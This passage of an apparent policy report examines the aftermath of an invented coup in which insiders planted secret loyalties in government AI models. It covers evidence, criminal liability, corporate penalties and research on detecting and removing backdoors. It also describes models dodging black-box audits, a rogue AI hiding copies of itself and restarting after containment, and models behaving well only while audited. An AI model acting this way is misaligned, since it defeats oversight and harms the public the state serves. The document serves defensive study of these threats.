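To help the public trust the evidence, the government could publish a cryptographic hash of every log and model file it seized, on the day of the arrests. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same hash. The hashes would reveal nothing useful to imitators. At the trial, experts for both sides could recompute them, and a match would show that nobody had altered the files since the arrests.

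It wouldn't show that the files were genuine on that day, since the six might already have edited them or officials might already have forged them. To show that, the government needs records that different people kept separately. Suppose the health ministry told a hospital to stay open, and the model delivered an order to close. The ministry would have the original order and the hospital would have the altered one. Publishing hundreds of such pairs, with staff from both places available to testify, would make forgery much less plausible, because a forger would have had to change records in many places and persuade all those people to lie.

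Citizens also can't inspect the model themselves, because most couldn't interpret its weights, and publishing them would give everyone the tool the plotters used. A public demonstration is more practical. Experts chosen by the opposition could write 200 ordinary government orders and insert the suspected trigger in 100 of them, picked at random. If the model altered nearly all the orders with the trigger and almost none of the others, the audience could see the backdoor work without understanding how it was built. To rule out a swapped model, the experts should first check that its hash matches that of backups made before the arrests.

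Such a demonstration can show that a loyalty exists, but it is much weaker evidence that a repaired model has none. A model that handled 300 test orders correctly might still mishandle about 1 per cent of similar ones, and the tests would miss any trigger that nobody had tried. Public proof of a repair would depend on what a technical audit can establish, and most people would have to take the audit's findings on trust.

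The American experiments suggest that sceptics pay attention to what their own side accepts, so a joint statement by auditors whom both the government and the opposition had picked should persuade more people than a longer report from a ministry. Since a single speech achieved nothing, the auditors should probably report every few months. They should publish any disagreements, because a leak would do more damage.

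Suspicion may also spread to every automated public service, including those that never used the company's models. A parent whose child is refused a school place by software cannot tell whether that software was compromised. The government could publish a register of the AI systems each service uses, with the supplier, the date of the last outside examination, and whether the system was running during the four days. It could also let anyone ask an official to redo an automated decision by hand. Few people might use this right, but having it would reassure others, and the requests would help investigators find altered decisions.

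The tax office could go further by having staff recheck a random sample of 2,000 assessments and publishing the share that were wrong. If 3 per cent of the sample were wrong, the error rate for all assessments would probably be between about 2.3 and 3.7 per cent. Citizens could compare that with the rate before the attempt. Outsiders should draw the sample, since officials might be tempted to pick easy cases.

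These measures would sometimes reveal problems. An office that finds a high error rate should publish it and let people use paper forms until the rate comes down. Trust in that office would probably fall for a while, as it should.

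## Who is answerable for acts carried out by AI systems

A citizen who discovers that a model altered her tax assessment will want to know who has to answer for it. A court can't imprison the model, and the head of the company may never have heard of her. Prosecutors would have to rely on laws against seizing power that legislators wrote with soldiers and crowds in mind, assuming that people would carry out each step.

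### Insurrection, coups and sedition in three countries

South Korea's Criminal Act defines insurrection as violence meant to subvert the constitution, for example by preventing the legislature from functioning. Participants below the ringleader face at least five years in prison if they helped plot or command the insurrection, and at most five if they merely went along.

Brazil's 2021 law on crimes against democratic institutions replaced a national security law from the military dictatorship. It created two separate offences: a coup offence for trying to depose the lawful government, and an abolition offence for trying to end democratic rule by stopping the branches of government from working. Both apply to the attempt itself because a plotter who succeeded would be unlikely to face trial.

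American law makes it a crime to incite, assist or engage in a rebellion. It is also a crime, called seditious conspiracy, for two or more people to agree to overthrow the government or oppose its authority by force. Prosecutors charged leaders of the Capitol attack with seditious conspiracy but charged nobody with rebellion.

| | South Korea: insurrection | Brazil: coup, and abolition of democratic rule | United States: seditious conspiracy |
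|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Violence, which courts take to include threats | Violence or serious threat | The plan must involve force, even if nobody uses it |
| People needed | A group | One, on the wording of the law | At least two |
| Preparation | A crime in itself | Generally no crime until the attempt begins | The agreement is the crime |
| Maximum penalty | Death | 12 years for the coup and 8 for abolition, plus any penalty for the violence | 20 years |

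Prosecutors may have more trouble proving force than dealing with the use of AI. The models in the invented case deceived officials but didn't threaten them. South Korea's Supreme Court has read "violence" broadly, ruling in 1997 that Chun Doo-hwan's extension of martial law to the whole country was itself a threat that counted as violence. Even so, the case would be much easier to prosecute if the models had told officials to obey or hospitals would lose power.

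Altered orders that sent police to detain legislators could also supply the force, even if the police didn't know about the plot. The same 1997 judgment held that plotters can commit insurrection through people who don't share their purpose, and American law punishes anyone who wilfully causes someone else to commit a crime.

If nobody used or planned force, prosecutors would need other charges. In the United States, conspiracy to defraud the government includes obstructing its lawful work by deceit, but it carries at most five years in prison. Deliberately damaging a computer system can bring ten. A legislature could make it an offence to secretly take control of the systems through which the state acts, but the new law couldn't apply to the six, who acted before it existed.

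### Agreement, preparation and witnesses

Conspiracy requires an agreement between people. American federal courts have held that someone who plots only with a government informer hasn't conspired with anybody, because the informer never meant to go through with it. A court would probably say the same of someone who plotted only with a model, whatever the model replied.

The head and the five associates agreed with one another, so a conspiracy charge would work against them. But if AI had replaced the associates too, American prosecutors could charge neither seditious conspiracy nor conspiracy to defraud, because both require at least two people. South Korea's law also assumes a group, though police who were deceived into helping might count as part of it. Of the three countries' laws, Brazil's has the wording that best fits a lone plotter.

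Conspiracy law also helps prosecutors reach leaders who gave no explicit order. Under an American rule from 1946, each conspirator answers for crimes that the others foreseeably commit to further the plot. If an associate blackmailed an official, the plot's leader could be guilty of it too. The rule wouldn't cover blackmail by an AI model, because a model can't be a conspirator. Prosecutors would instead have to prove what the leader personally intended or foresaw. They couldn't start by proving the model's guilt either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts can't straightforwardly apply concepts such as intent to AI systems.

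Preparation for a coup is hard to recognise because it can look like ordinary engineering. Training a model to prioritise instructions from the head of an organisation could be the start of a coup or a feature of an office assistant. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced systems only internally, where a few people could accumulate power undetected. The paper recommends rules on who may use these systems and under what conditions. Such rules would also help prosecutors, because a secret breach of a written rule is easier to prove than a motive.

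South Korean law sets a minimum of three years in prison for preparing an insurrection, and courts must reduce or waive the penalty for anyone who surrenders before the violence begins. A law like this lets the police act early. However, researchers sometimes train hidden loyalties into models to test whether auditors can find them, and an offence that didn't require proof of intent to seize power could expose those researchers to prosecution.

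The shortage of witnesses is worst when prosecutors have to prove who gave the orders. At an ordinary coup trial, they can call the officers who received the orders, but here the orders went to AI models. The company's logs could help, but the defence can't cross-examine them. The model's own account of what the head told it would be weak evidence, since the plotters trained it to serve the head.

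### What prosecutors must prove about each person

Prosecutors must prove that the organisers meant to take power illegally. Taking part isn't always enough to convict, as the Seoul court showed when it acquitted two generals in October 2026. The leader's most likely defence is that the model acted on its own, which is no longer far-fetched. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

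The head might also admit to giving a vague instruction, such as "keep the ministries calm", and deny having wanted anything illegal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, accept that it can be unjust to hold a person fully responsible when an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous command. Prosecutors would respond with evidence from the training files. An accident is unlikely to make the systems in twelve agencies favour the same person, and it wouldn't explain a trigger phrase that only the plotters knew.

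Suppose two of the associates built the loyalty in, and a dozen engineers ran parts of the training for them. To convict an engineer of helping, American prosecutors must show that the engineer knew of the crime in advance and intended to assist it. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, but only if the engineer believed wrongdoing was highly likely and took steps to avoid finding out.

An engineer would probably say that the work looked like an exercise for auditors. Investigators can check this by looking for a written plan and a model kept away from customers, which a real exercise would normally have. They can also check whether the engineer objected when the company installed the model in ministries, as someone who believed it was part of an exercise should have.

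A manager who ignored warnings is harder to convict, since neglect isn't an intention to overthrow the government. The manager would argue that the warning was vague and arrived with fifty others. But the law sometimes punishes managers for neglect alone. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. He had known of the problem and left it to subordinates, and the law didn't require proof that he meant any harm. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

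A similar offence could apply to managers of AI companies who fail to investigate a credible report of tampering. The penalty could be a fine or a ban on managing such companies. Long prison terms would be unfair for an offence that requires no guilty intent. A manager who deleted the report after the arrests could face a much more serious charge of obstruction.

The operators include company staff who installed the models and officials who passed on altered orders. Prosecutors would have to prove that these operators knew an order was false or illegal. Most could say that it came through the usual channel and looked normal. An official who approved 400 messages a day may have been careless without being part of the plot. The defence that an order looked normal would fail if anyone could see that the order was criminal, such as one to shoot peaceful demonstrators.

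The 3,000 staff who had no knowledge of the plot and no intent to further it have a complete defence. Prosecutors shouldn't infer knowledge or intent from a person's access to the models or ownership of shares that would have gained value if the plot had succeeded. These staff are more likely to be harmed by the penalty imposed on their employer than by prosecution.

### What to do with the company

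Whether prosecutors can charge the company depends on the country. American courts can convict a company of an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company's lawyers would argue that its head wanted personal power and nearly ruined the business. Brazil allows criminal charges against companies essentially only for environmental crimes, and South Korea only where a statute specifically provides for them. Both governments would have to rely more on civil and administrative measures.

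Supporters of fining the company want to give its owners and directors a reason to watch its head. But if the head owns 10 per cent of the company, a $2 billion fine costs him or her $200 million and the other owners $1.8 billion. Losing $200 million would do little to deter someone who expects to rule a country. A large fine could also leave the company without enough money to repair its models. In 1981 the American law professor John Coffee proposed that companies pay fines in newly issued shares, which reduces the owners' stakes but doesn't use the company's cash.

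The court-appointed administrator who runs the company during the investigation could stay on. That would be the easiest measure to reverse, but it doesn't settle who will own the company afterwards, and the head might still hold enough voting shares to choose the next board.

A forced sale would settle that, but few buyers could afford a leading AI company. The most likely buyers already run a rival or have friends in government, so the sale might concentrate power further. Supporters of a break-up want to avoid this by dividing the company, as the Allies did with IG Farben, the German chemical company that had used slave labour at Auschwitz. Its main successors, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, became large companies themselves. A model is harder to divide than a set of factories, because each successor would probably want a copy of the weights, and every additional copy would need to be guarded.

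Public ownership also has a precedent. In January 1945 the French government nationalised Renault as a punishment for working for the German occupiers. Louis Renault had died in custody before any trial, so no court had found him guilty. The state kept majority control until the 1990s. Supporters can argue that the plot showed the danger of unchecked private control of AI. But a government that owned the company would gain the same exclusive access to powerful models that made the plot possible.

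All these penalties can hurt people who did nothing wrong. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation in 2002, the firm gave up auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In the invented case, closing the company would put 3,000 innocent people out of work, and the twelve agencies and any hospital or bank using its models would have to replace them quickly.

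The penalty should therefore mainly target the head's control of the company. A court could suspend the head's voting rights on the day it appoints the administrator. After a conviction, it could confiscate the head's shares and sell them to many small investors, with a cap on how many each may buy. No employee would lose a job as a result. If the directors had ignored repeated warnings, a fine paid in shares would be fair too. Breaking up the company or taking it into public ownership would make sense only if nobody could make it safe under new owners.

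### Compensation and the SAFE AI Act

None of this would compensate the citizen with the altered tax bill. She might sue the tax office, but legal immunity often protects governments from such claims. The obvious alternative would be to sue the company, which several American proposals would make easier.

Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the act as draft legislation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* sets out a bill that would make developers liable for defective design and for failing to warn of dangers.

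A model law in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) goes further by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The institute compares advanced AI to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Strict liability would suit an AI-enabled coup, because victims wouldn't have to find out which of 3,046 people knew what. But four days of altered tax bills might not count as catastrophic harm.

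The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives, released an outline on 19 November 2026. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the full discussion draft on 2 December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the strongest of three serious proposals in Congress, but complain that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. They also note that one Republican backer doesn't guarantee that it will pass.

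The act's liability rule covers "unintended" actions, so it seems aimed at accidents rather than coups, which are intended at least by the people who plan them. It could still help victims of a plot. If the head persuaded a civil court that the model had acted alone, the company might have to pay for an unintended action. If the court found that the head had planned it, victims could sue over a deliberate wrong. In a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove intent, the head could still argue that the model acted alone.

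The European Union has a wider gap in liability rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules after the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

Liability may not make companies much more careful, because insurers often pay the claims. Some participants in O'Keefe and Winter's workshop doubted that insurers could price the risks of AI well enough to reward safer companies. Insurance doesn't seem to have improved security practices much in the similar field of cybersecurity. Other participants thought that rules like those making employers liable for their staff could work for private companies. Few disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

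### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

That weakness is the main reason for a proposal to design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their principals only within the law. The law would place duties directly on the agents and require developers to build agents that fulfil those duties. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and fear that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

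Their reasoning starts from the ordinary law of agency, which they say assumes that human agents must obey the law themselves and will answer for breaking it (quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). An employee told to forge a document may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent trained only to do what its principal wants has neither reason to refuse.

Courts could try to punish AI agents instead. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions, including disabling an agent, confiscating its assets and destroying it, but says they would be very difficult to design. Destroying one copy of a model does little if others exist, and there may be no reason to think the threat would change the model's behaviour. In theory, an agent disposed to respect the law would comply without threats, and might follow the law's purpose as well as its wording.

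Older proposals for law-abiding machines relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and court decisions directly. An OpenAI model was earning A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. Knowing the law is therefore a smaller obstacle than deciding how strictly an agent should apply it. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and an agent that refused every doubtful request would be of little use to a ministry.

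A coup makes the problem harder because the dispute may be about who can lawfully give orders. Yoon says his martial law decree was within his powers. While soldiers were already on their way to parliament, an AI agent in the defence ministry would have had to predict what the Constitutional Court would decide months later. A sensible rule might be for AI agents to refuse orders that would stop a court or legislature from meeting, and to ask a human lawyer about the rest. Even that rule wouldn't stop a leader who first changed the law, as Turkey's government did by decree.

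AI agents' refusal to break the law would be most effective against a president or minister who tried to misuse agents that someone else had built honestly. It would be less effective against the plotters in the invented case, because people who can train a secret loyalty into a model can also train it to ignore the law for them.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before governments give AI agents any power, they verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. For the company's models, that test would have to include illegal orders that contain the plotters' trigger phrase.

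## Whether the AI systems can be used again

The government could avoid that test by scrapping the models, as many people would want after an attempted coup, but it would lose tools that twelve agencies used every day and evidence that the courts need. Deleting the known copies would also leave the hidden ones in place.

### Destroy, seal, repair or retrain

The case for destroying the models is that no test can yet prove a model free of secret loyalties, and someone could steal or misuse any copy the state keeps. If another supplier's model can do the same work, the government loses little by deleting the company's models.

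Sealing a copy of the model as evidence protects both sides at trial. The head of the company may claim that the model acted on its own, and defence experts can't test that claim if the model has been deleted. Investigators can also use the sealed copy to identify stray copies, or to test a trigger that an associate discloses years later. Sealing a copy doesn't, however, restore the services that agencies ran on the model.

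Repair means retraining or editing the model so that the loyalty no longer affects its behavior. This is probably the quickest way to restore full service, because the agencies' staff and software already work with the model. Repair is attractive to a government that has no other supplier of a comparable model, but only if somebody can tell whether it succeeded.

The company could also retrain from an earlier version, since developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. If investigators can establish when the six organisers first interfered, the company can go back to a copy from before that date and repeat the later training with data that outsiders have checked. This fails if investigators get the date wrong. It also takes longer than a repair, but nobody has to find everything wrong with the corrupted model.

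A government can combine these options, for example by sealing one copy, deleting the rest and training a replacement from an earlier version. The hardest choice is whether ministries should run a repaired model while they wait for the replacement.

### Why the order of steps matters

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how governments might respond when an AI system escapes human control. They would first contain it by cutting it off from computers, networks or power, then neutralise the threat, and only afterwards lift the restrictions and recover. A contained system may only be dormant, so lifting the restrictions too early returns the situation to where it stood before. The US standards agency NIST recommends a similar order for ordinary computer break-ins.

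Gruetzemacher wrote the framework for loss of control to AI, and for catastrophes severe enough to justify shutting down networks or power stations. In one example, a rogue AI hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the authorities relax. In the invented case, an accomplice with a stolen disk could also follow the news and restart the AI at such a moment. The reasoning therefore applies to human plotters too, who would also have learned from their failure.

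For the invented case, the order would be:

1. The agencies disconnect the models and change every password and key the models could have seen.
2. Investigators copy the models, the logs and the training records.
3. Auditors examine the copies on isolated machines.
4. A court decides what to do with each model, after hearing the auditors and the agencies.
5. The agencies restore services one at a time, starting where a mistake would do the least harm.

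Going straight from the first step to the last could restart the attempt to seize power. Officials will be tempted to do so because they deal with most breakdowns by restarting the system.

If neutralising the threat means finding every copy of the weights, the agencies might never reconnect anything. Gruetzemacher notes that leaving the restrictions in place permanently would be the surest method, but doubts that governments would accept the burden. It is more practical to judge the threat by what a hidden copy could still do. Once an agency has changed its keys, a hidden copy has to break in like any other hacking tool, so the agency can return to normal work while the search continues.

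### What investigators should save

Besides the weights, investigators need the earlier saved versions, the company's training data, the code, the standing instructions each agency's model received, and the logs showing who changed what. They should copy the contents of each machine before switching it off, since some information is lost when the power is cut.

The agencies' own records of the four days may be the most useful of all, because they include messages that set off the models' loyalty. An auditor who examines a model before a coup has to guess what would do so. Suppose the models altered 600 of the 90,000 orders they handled. Investigators could look for a phrase, a name or a time of day that the 600 share and the others lack, then run the same orders through an isolated copy with that feature removed.

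Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training a model. It also raises the possibility that a plotter leaves the official model alone and secretly swaps in a different one, and its author suspects that leading companies can't yet reliably prevent this. If the six did that, the official training records would show no sign of it. Investigators should therefore start by checking whether the weights running in each ministry match the file the company says it trained.

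### What audits can find

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested whether auditors could detect models that secretly favoured a particular politician. In certain circumstances the models encouraged users to commit extreme acts that would help the politician, but otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The auditing methods were all black-box, meaning they examined only what the models said and did.

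The researchers varied how much the auditors knew. At the lowest level, the auditors knew only that models can have hidden aims. At higher levels they knew the circumstances that set off the loyalty, or the politician's name, or both. They tried five methods, such as questioning the model directly or writing the start of an answer for it to finish, and collected 30 responses for each method and model.

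When the auditors didn't know the politician's name, no response revealed the loyalty, even if they knew the circumstances. When they knew the name, at most 5 out of 30 responses revealed it, and many combinations of method and model still produced none. An AI agent that held whole conversations with the models couldn't reliably tell loyal ones from ordinary ones until it had both the name and the circumstances. The loyalty then appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models.

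Pressing a model that hard also causes false alarms. One ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations. Auditors therefore need to ask the same questions about other people. Lamerton and Roger did this with one model, using the five simpler methods. They found that 18 per cent of responses favoured the true principal, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for each of four other politicians.

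After a failed plot, auditors may already know whom the AI system was meant to serve, which makes a secret loyalty easier to find. Suppose the system could plausibly be loyal to any of 200 people or groups and act on that loyalty in any of 50 circumstances. At 20 conversations per combination, auditors would need 200,000 conversations, but only 1,000 if they already knew the beneficiary. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, likewise think that a loyalty's focus on a specific principal helps defenders. But an associate may have planted a separate loyalty to themselves, so auditors should test for loyalty to every known plotter. If there were six, this would still take only 6,000 conversations.

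Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. The result was three of five when a sixteenth was planted, and one of three at about 3 per cent. These numbers are tiny, but picking at random would have found far fewer, and a single genuine find shows investigators where to look next. The researchers warn that a skilled attacker might disguise the data well enough to escape this check.

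In a large training set, false alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million examples are planted, and the checker catches 80 per cent of them but also flags one innocent example in 1,000. It would flag 800 planted examples and about 10,000 innocent ones. Reviewers could check them all in a few weeks, but only if the company kept the data and the six didn't delete it.

Auditors who can look inside a model may do better still. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests on versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that had been trained to have habits they wouldn't admit to. An AI investigator found the habit 42 to 44 per cent of the time without any tool for altering the model's internal activity, and 83 to 91 per cent of the time with a tool that pushed that activity towards honesty. An older tool of the same kind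 did slightly worse than no tool, so access to a model's internal activity doesn't guarantee success. The tests also didn't cover secret loyalties.

Another way to look for a backdoor is to compare the suspect model with a trusted earlier copy. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this by looking for words to which later training had made the model unusually sensitive. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked word out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. However, an attacker who knows the method can defeat it, and finding the trigger doesn't remove the backdoor, which still worked 97 per cent of the time after Khilar restored the examined weights to their earlier values. The result is still a good reason to save old versions.

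Khilar also cites mathematical proofs that, for some types of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The proofs may not cover a loyalty that plotters trained into a system, but they do mean a minister shouldn't promise the public that auditors will find everything.

### Repair when investigators know the trigger

Sometimes investigators will learn the trigger from the altered orders or from an associate seeking a shorter sentence. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, tested a repair method for this situation called NEEDLE. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, finds the direction in which the trigger shifts that activity, and edits the weights so they no longer shift it that way. It does not require a clean copy of the model or the original training data.

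The table shows averages over six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters, Gemma and Qwen. Two of the alternatives retrain the model on ordinary examples, one with the known trigger inserted and one without it. CROW is a retraining method that doesn't need the trigger.

| Method | Backdoor still works, Gemma | Backdoor still works, Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma | Ability lost, Qwen |
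|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | None | None |
| Ordinary examples with the trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% | None | None |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |

NEEDLE worked less well on some backdoors than the averages suggest. It completely removed those that inserted a secret key into computer code, but one that made Qwen refuse to work still succeeded 15.5 per cent of the time. This weakness is worrying here because the models in the invented case withheld orders as well as altering them.

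The repair can also damage a model's safety training. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE is designed to protect the refusal directions, but Gemma's rate of harmful answers still rose by about four percentage points on average. Qwen's rate fell by about the same amount.

An average of 5 per cent is much better than 99, but it is still too high for a ministry. If the trigger appeared in 400 orders a day, the repaired model would still mishandle about 20 of them.

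### Repair when nobody knows the trigger

Defenders who don't know a backdoor's trigger can add a backdoor of their own and then remove it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one.

This can work because backdoors with the same purpose tend to change a model's internal activity in similar ways. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for backdoors with the same kind of trigger, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1 in the middle and later parts of the model, where 1 means an identical direction. The paper's method substantially weakened unknown backdoors in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It requires defenders to know what the backdoor is for, which they may well know after a failed coup.

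*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters that could use software tools. Its original backdoors made it do things like delete files or transfer money. Adding a second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the originals. Others survived wholly or partly, and in some cases the old trigger set off the new behaviour.

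Removing the second backdoor then got rid of most of the original backdoors that remained after the first step. In 35 of 40 runs, the original finally worked less than 5 per cent of the time. The first step always weakened or removed the original when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names or two languages. So an associate who can't remember the exact phrase, but knows it was the name of a town, could still help.

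Plotters might install several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, adding another erased only about 36 per cent of the earlier ones. Removing one whose trigger they knew also cleared 52 of the 60 others they checked, but eight remained. They also found traces of the old trigger inside a repaired model that no longer responded to it. Nobody knows whether later training could revive such a backdoor.

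In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others, using eight kinds of backdoor in six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German usually removed the French one too. In one model, removing the backdoors that changed text to uppercase or lowercase also removed the French one. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived almost every attempt to remove other backdoors. Further training on ordinary text had no effect on any of them.

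Transfer was strongest when two removals changed the model in similar ways. But every trigger was three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd phrases of that length. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that other triggers might behave differently.

All of these repairs are for backdoors with a trigger. A more capable model might instead decide for itself when to serve its principal, leaving defenders no trigger phrase to search for. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists whether secret loyalties can be removed after training as an open research question.

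### How far small models can guide a government

Most of these repair experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the weight comparison used even smaller ones. The leading systems are much more capable and might recognise an audit and behave well until it ended, which none of the small models had to do. In January 2026, Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but expected this to change as models got better at hiding things. In May, Lamerton and Roger found that a narrow loyalty already escaped such audits in models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

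A bigger difference is that the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew every trigger and could measure whether a repair had worked. A ministry trying to remove an unknown backdoor could not measure this. It would see the model behave normally, but the model also behaved normally before the attempt.

On the other hand, the experiments leave out much of what investigators would have after a real plot, including witnesses, company records and far more computing power, so neither 5 nor 56 per cent is a reliable forecast for a frontier system. The experiments are better evidence of which information helps. Knowing the trigger makes a repair much more reliable, and knowing the principal or the backdoor's purpose helps somewhat even when the trigger is unknown.

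### Orders to delete models and promises to keep them

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made companies destroy AI models, though for reasons other than an attempt to seize power. It accused Everalbum, a photo app, of misusing its customers' pictures. The settlement, described by the law firm Mintz (2024), gave the company ninety days to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. The FTC later reached similar settlements with WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, with Edmodo, and with Rite Aid.

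Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy to the Cambridge Analytica case. It explains that a model keeps what it learned from the data, so a company that deleted only the data would still benefit from it. The FTC may now be less keen on this remedy. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures" and that a remedy has to solve the problem.

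These cases show that a regulator can get a company to delete a model, but they are a weak guide to what should follow a coup. The FTC wanted to take away what companies had gained unfairly. It didn't have to worry about a hidden copy attacking the state, and in Everalbum's case the company itself confirmed the deletion. A ninety-day deadline would probably expire before the first trial. A court that orders deletion after a plot should exempt the sealed evidence until the last appeal is over, and should send its own experts to check the company's machines.

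At least one developer, Anthropic, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Policies like this give investigators old versions to compare and perhaps to restart from. But a company's promise can't override a court order, and a corrupted model shouldn't stay on the premises of the company where the plotters worked.

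### Hidden copies, successors and software

Comparing hashes won't identify a stray copy if an accomplice has altered even one of its weights. Investigators who find a suspicious file should also compare its weights with those of the sealed copy. Two models that share nearly all their weights almost certainly have a common origin.

Successor models are harder to deal with because the compromised model may have passed on its loyalty by writing training examples or training code for them. Researchers have found that a model can pass on traits through examples that look harmless, so reading the training data may not rule this out.

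Investigators need a record of which models helped to make which. If the corrupted model helped to train two others, and each of those helped to train two more, seven models are under suspicion. The "in whole or in part" rule from the Everalbum case would cover all seven. That would be too strict for a final order, since some may be clean, but it is sensible for deciding which models to take offline first. Auditors also shouldn't use any of the seven to check the others.

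A version of the model saved before the plot is a safe starting point for retraining only if none of the data used to retrain it came from a suspect model. To be sure of that, the company might have to discard a year's progress, and its replacement model would then be weaker than its rivals' models.

Compromised models may also have written software that is still running, and if an agency ignores it, the plotters may have a way back in after the models are gone. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular coding model in 2028. The company discovers this nine months later, and by then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so government and industry have to rewrite enormous amounts of it. An agency might not have to rewrite as much. It could start with the code that handles passwords, payments and orders, and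 rewrite whatever its experts can't check.

### Getting twelve agencies working again

People who favour destroying all the AI systems at once tend to underestimate how much governments already rely on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications a week, and the model used to handle 8,000 of them. Without it, staff working overtime manage 3,000. After twelve weeks, 84,000 applications are waiting. If a replacement allows the agency to process 14,000 a week, it needs another 21 weeks to catch up. A three-month shutdown would therefore cause delays for more than seven months, and some applicants couldn't pay their rent.

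Agencies can reduce the harm without trusting the model. A pension office can repeat last month's payments and correct them later, and a tax office can extend its deadlines. A hospital can't put off its work, so it should get staff and another supplier's system first. Each agency needs to know in advance which of its tasks can wait.

A repaired model could reasonably be used where errors are easy to spot and do little harm. It might summarise public documents or sort applications into categories, with an official or an unrelated model checking the results. Gruetzemacher recommends that systems return in a "safe mode" with diagnostics still running. For a ministry, that could mean a model that drafts text but can't send it, issue payments or contact other models. Technicians should also check every day that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

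Banerjee and Aarne include this kind of monitoring, which researchers call AI control, among their defences because certainty about a model may never be possible. It works badly for tasks that nobody has time to check, which are the tasks an agency most wants AI to do. If checking the repaired model's work takes as long as doing it by hand, the agency should leave the model off and hire people until the replacement is ready.

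A repaired model shouldn't carry orders between agencies again, however well it does in tests. A single altered message could send police to the wrong building. A digitally signed email would be enough to deliver an order unchanged, so the government has little to gain from taking that risk.

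## Which institutional changes would block a second attempt

Signed emails would prevent a repeat of the invented plot in the same form, but the next plotters may use other methods or hold different jobs. The six organisers attacked the state from inside a company. A president or prime minister already lawfully commands the army and the ministries, so a safeguard that catches a dishonest engineer may do nothing to stop a head of government.

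### Where a second attempt might come from

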